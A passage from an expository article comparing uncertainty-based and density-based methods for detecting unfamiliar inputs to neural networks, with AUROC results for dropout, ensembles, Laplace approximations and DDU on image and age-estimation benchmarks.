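exceeds a threshold. For any rate of false alarms, no other score catches more unfamiliar inputs, and none has a higher AUROC.

Epistemic uncertainty can differ from this ratio completely. Suppose a car's training images come from one city and the unfamiliar images from another:

| Scene | Share of familiar images | Share of unfamiliar images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
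| Night | 9% | 30% | 3.3 |
| Snow | 1% | 60% | 60 |

The ratio detects images from the second city with an AUROC of 0.93. If the training set contained a million images, it would include 10,000 snowy scenes, enough for the network to learn to label them well. As the training set grows, epistemic uncertainty approaches zero for all three kinds of scene and stops distinguishing them, while the ratios stay the same. Li and colleagues base much of their case against uncertainty-based detectors on this contrast, and describe such detectors as answering the wrong question.

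The argument is strongest when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, as they do here. In Young's example, the training data never include x = 1, so the uncertainty there never shrinks. Even a small overlap would eventually remove it. If one training example in a thousand comes from x = 1, the expected mutual information there falls from 0.63 nats after 100 examples to 0.25 after 1,000 and 0.00003 after 10,000. Young proves a more general version with noisy labels at x = 1, where the number of examples required still grows as the inverse of the overlap.

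Lower uncertainty can even help a detector if it occurs only on familiar inputs. In the two-weight example, going from 10 training examples to 1,000 lowers the standard deviation at the familiar input from 0.31 to 0.03 but leaves it at 1.41 at the unfamiliar input. The AUROC drops only when uncertainty falls faster on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, or when both uncertainties become too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

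### Shrinkage in real networks

To measure the effect of more data, Rosso and colleagues trained ResNets with dropout on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images, repeating each run ten times. The average mutual information on a fixed test set fell as a power of N, the number of training images. Deep ensembles and posterior samplers gave similar curves. In theory, mutual information should fall in proportion to 1/N in simple models with a single best setting of the parameters, but the rates in deep networks varied with the architecture and the training settings.

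Dropout's mutual information also fell on corrupted copies of the test images, although the added training images were all clean. This is consistent with the concern that training on familiar data makes a network more confident about other inputs too. But the corrupted images still show familiar classes, and an average over them doesn't show whether they became harder to distinguish from clean ones. Rosso and colleagues interpret their curves as favorable to Bayesian methods because the uncertainty was still far from negligible with the largest training sets.

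Epistemic uncertainty did not always fall with more data. It rose when the researchers combined dropout with sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for flat regions of the loss. For the pretrained language model Phi-2 with Laplace-LoRA, it stayed flat regardless of the amount of fine-tuning data. The researchers suspect that Phi-2 had already learned from its huge pretraining set most of what the fine-tuning examples could teach.

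Model size has a less consistent effect, as the earlier comparison of IVON and dropout showed. Dropout's mutual information fell slowly as image transformers grew, and a tenfold increase in parameters would reduce it by at most about 37%. In 2024, Andreas Kirsch reported a sharper collapse in disagreement among ensemble members in large models and suggested that a large network may already act as an ensemble of smaller ones.

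Suppose small networks give class A a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1 on some unfamiliar input, equally often. The mutual information across many of them is 0.368 nats. If each large network averages 100 such small networks internally, the large networks all give probabilities close to 0.5, typically within 0.04. The mutual information among them is only about 0.003 nats, because the averaging hides the disagreement inside each network. The entropy of the averaged prediction is still 0.693 nats, so a detector based on total uncertainty would flag this input even though one based on mutual information would miss it.

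Young proves that ensembles can also underestimate uncertainty, but for a different reason. If networks train on many tasks like the coin-flip example, each with its own hidden bit J, every network learns to predict a probability of 0.5 at x = 1. The ensemble members then agree perfectly, so their mutual information is zero, although the true value is 0.693.

Another weakness of an ensemble trained on a single dataset is that its uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs depends on α, the spread of its random starting weights. For a linear model that fits the data exactly, Young shows that the variance of the ensemble's predictions is α² times the squared length of the part of the input that lies in directions absent from the training data. In the two-weight example, the ensemble without weight decay matched the exact posterior's standard deviation of 1.41 at the unfamiliar input only because α was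 1. With α = 0.1, its standard deviation would be 0.14. People usually choose α to make training stable, so a match with the posterior would be a coincidence.

### Back to the faces

The age-estimation test adds evidence that the question itself is part of the problem. Besides the linear classifier, which had labelled examples to learn from, Paplhám and colleagues tested a much cruder score, the length of the feature vector, with shorter vectors counting as less familiar. The last column gives the average AUROC for two sets of ordinary photographs of objects and places:

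| Score | Faces without people | Objects and places |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, rate 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.796 |
| Mean-field network | 0.671 | 0.678 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.620 | 0.628 |
| Laplace, last layer | 0.563 | 0.530 |
| Length of the feature vector | 0.538 | 0.910 |

Monte Carlo dropout ranked first of 14 methods on the faces without people, and second on objects and places. This is its strongest result in any of these comparisons, though 0.675 is still too low to be of much use.

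The length of the feature vector detected unfamiliar images of objects and places better than any of the methods did. These images produced unusually short feature vectors, and short vectors tend to lower the variance computed by methods that treat the last layers as random, as in the example where halving the features halved the Laplace standard deviation. This could be why last-layer Laplace performed close to chance. Length was almost useless for detecting the faces, whose feature vectors had nearly normal lengths.

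### Knowing when one will be wrong

One can defend epistemic uncertainty by arguing that it shouldn't have to detect unfamiliar inputs. Users often need to know whether the system's answer will be wrong. If the network labels a snowy street correctly, they don't need a warning, however rare snow was in training.

On this view, uncertainty should shrink with more data because errors do too. When Paplhám and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on growing random samples, the average regret, the part of the loss that a perfect predictor would avoid, fell from 2.19 nats with 2,000 labelled images to 0.59 with 10,000.

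They also constructed a one-dimensional problem with a known true function, noise and training data density, so they could compute the ideal score for each task. The ideal score for detecting unfamiliar inputs flagged a region with few training examples. The ideal score for regret flagged inputs where the fitted curve was wrong, mainly where the true function oscillates quickly. Each score flagged 20% of the inputs, and at most 35% of the inputs flagged by either score were flagged by both. The two tasks therefore need different scores, even with perfect knowledge of the problem.

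This defence works for snow but not for the tree stump, because none of the network's 19 classes is a correct label for a stump. Similarly, a doll has no age to estimate. Any confident answer for these inputs is an error, so even a user who cares only about errors would want a warning, and the methods in the face test mostly failed to give one.

### Measuring density instead

The main alternative is to estimate how common an input's features were in training and flag inputs whose features have low density. DDU does this by fitting a Gaussian to the features of each class. This density is the denominator of the ideal ratio, so if unfamiliar inputs were spread evenly over the feature space, ranking inputs by low density would give the best ranking those features allow.

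Paplhám and colleagues tested DDU on eight specialized image collections, using images from the other collections as unfamiliar inputs. DDU had the highest average AUROC of 15 methods, at 0.921. Last-layer Laplace had 0.843, a deep ensemble 0.790, and dropout with a rate of 0.5 had 0.680.

DDU came 14th of 15 at ranking familiar images by regret. Its normalized score was 0.95, barely better than a random order, while dropout scored 0.55. These networks learned from the full range of human labels for each image. With one label per image, DDU was still the best detector on average and came ninth on regret. A system that has to catch both unfamiliar inputs and its own mistakes on familiar ones may therefore need a separate score for each.

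Density isn't a reliable replacement either. In the age-estimation test, DDU's AUROC was 0.536 for faces without people and 0.223 for objects and places, so it usually assigned a higher density to a picture of a room or a landscape than to a real face. The short feature vectors may again be the cause, because a Gaussian has its highest density at its centre, and inputs that barely activate the network can end up near it. The training set was also small for this method, averaging about 41 photographs for each of the 101 possible ages.
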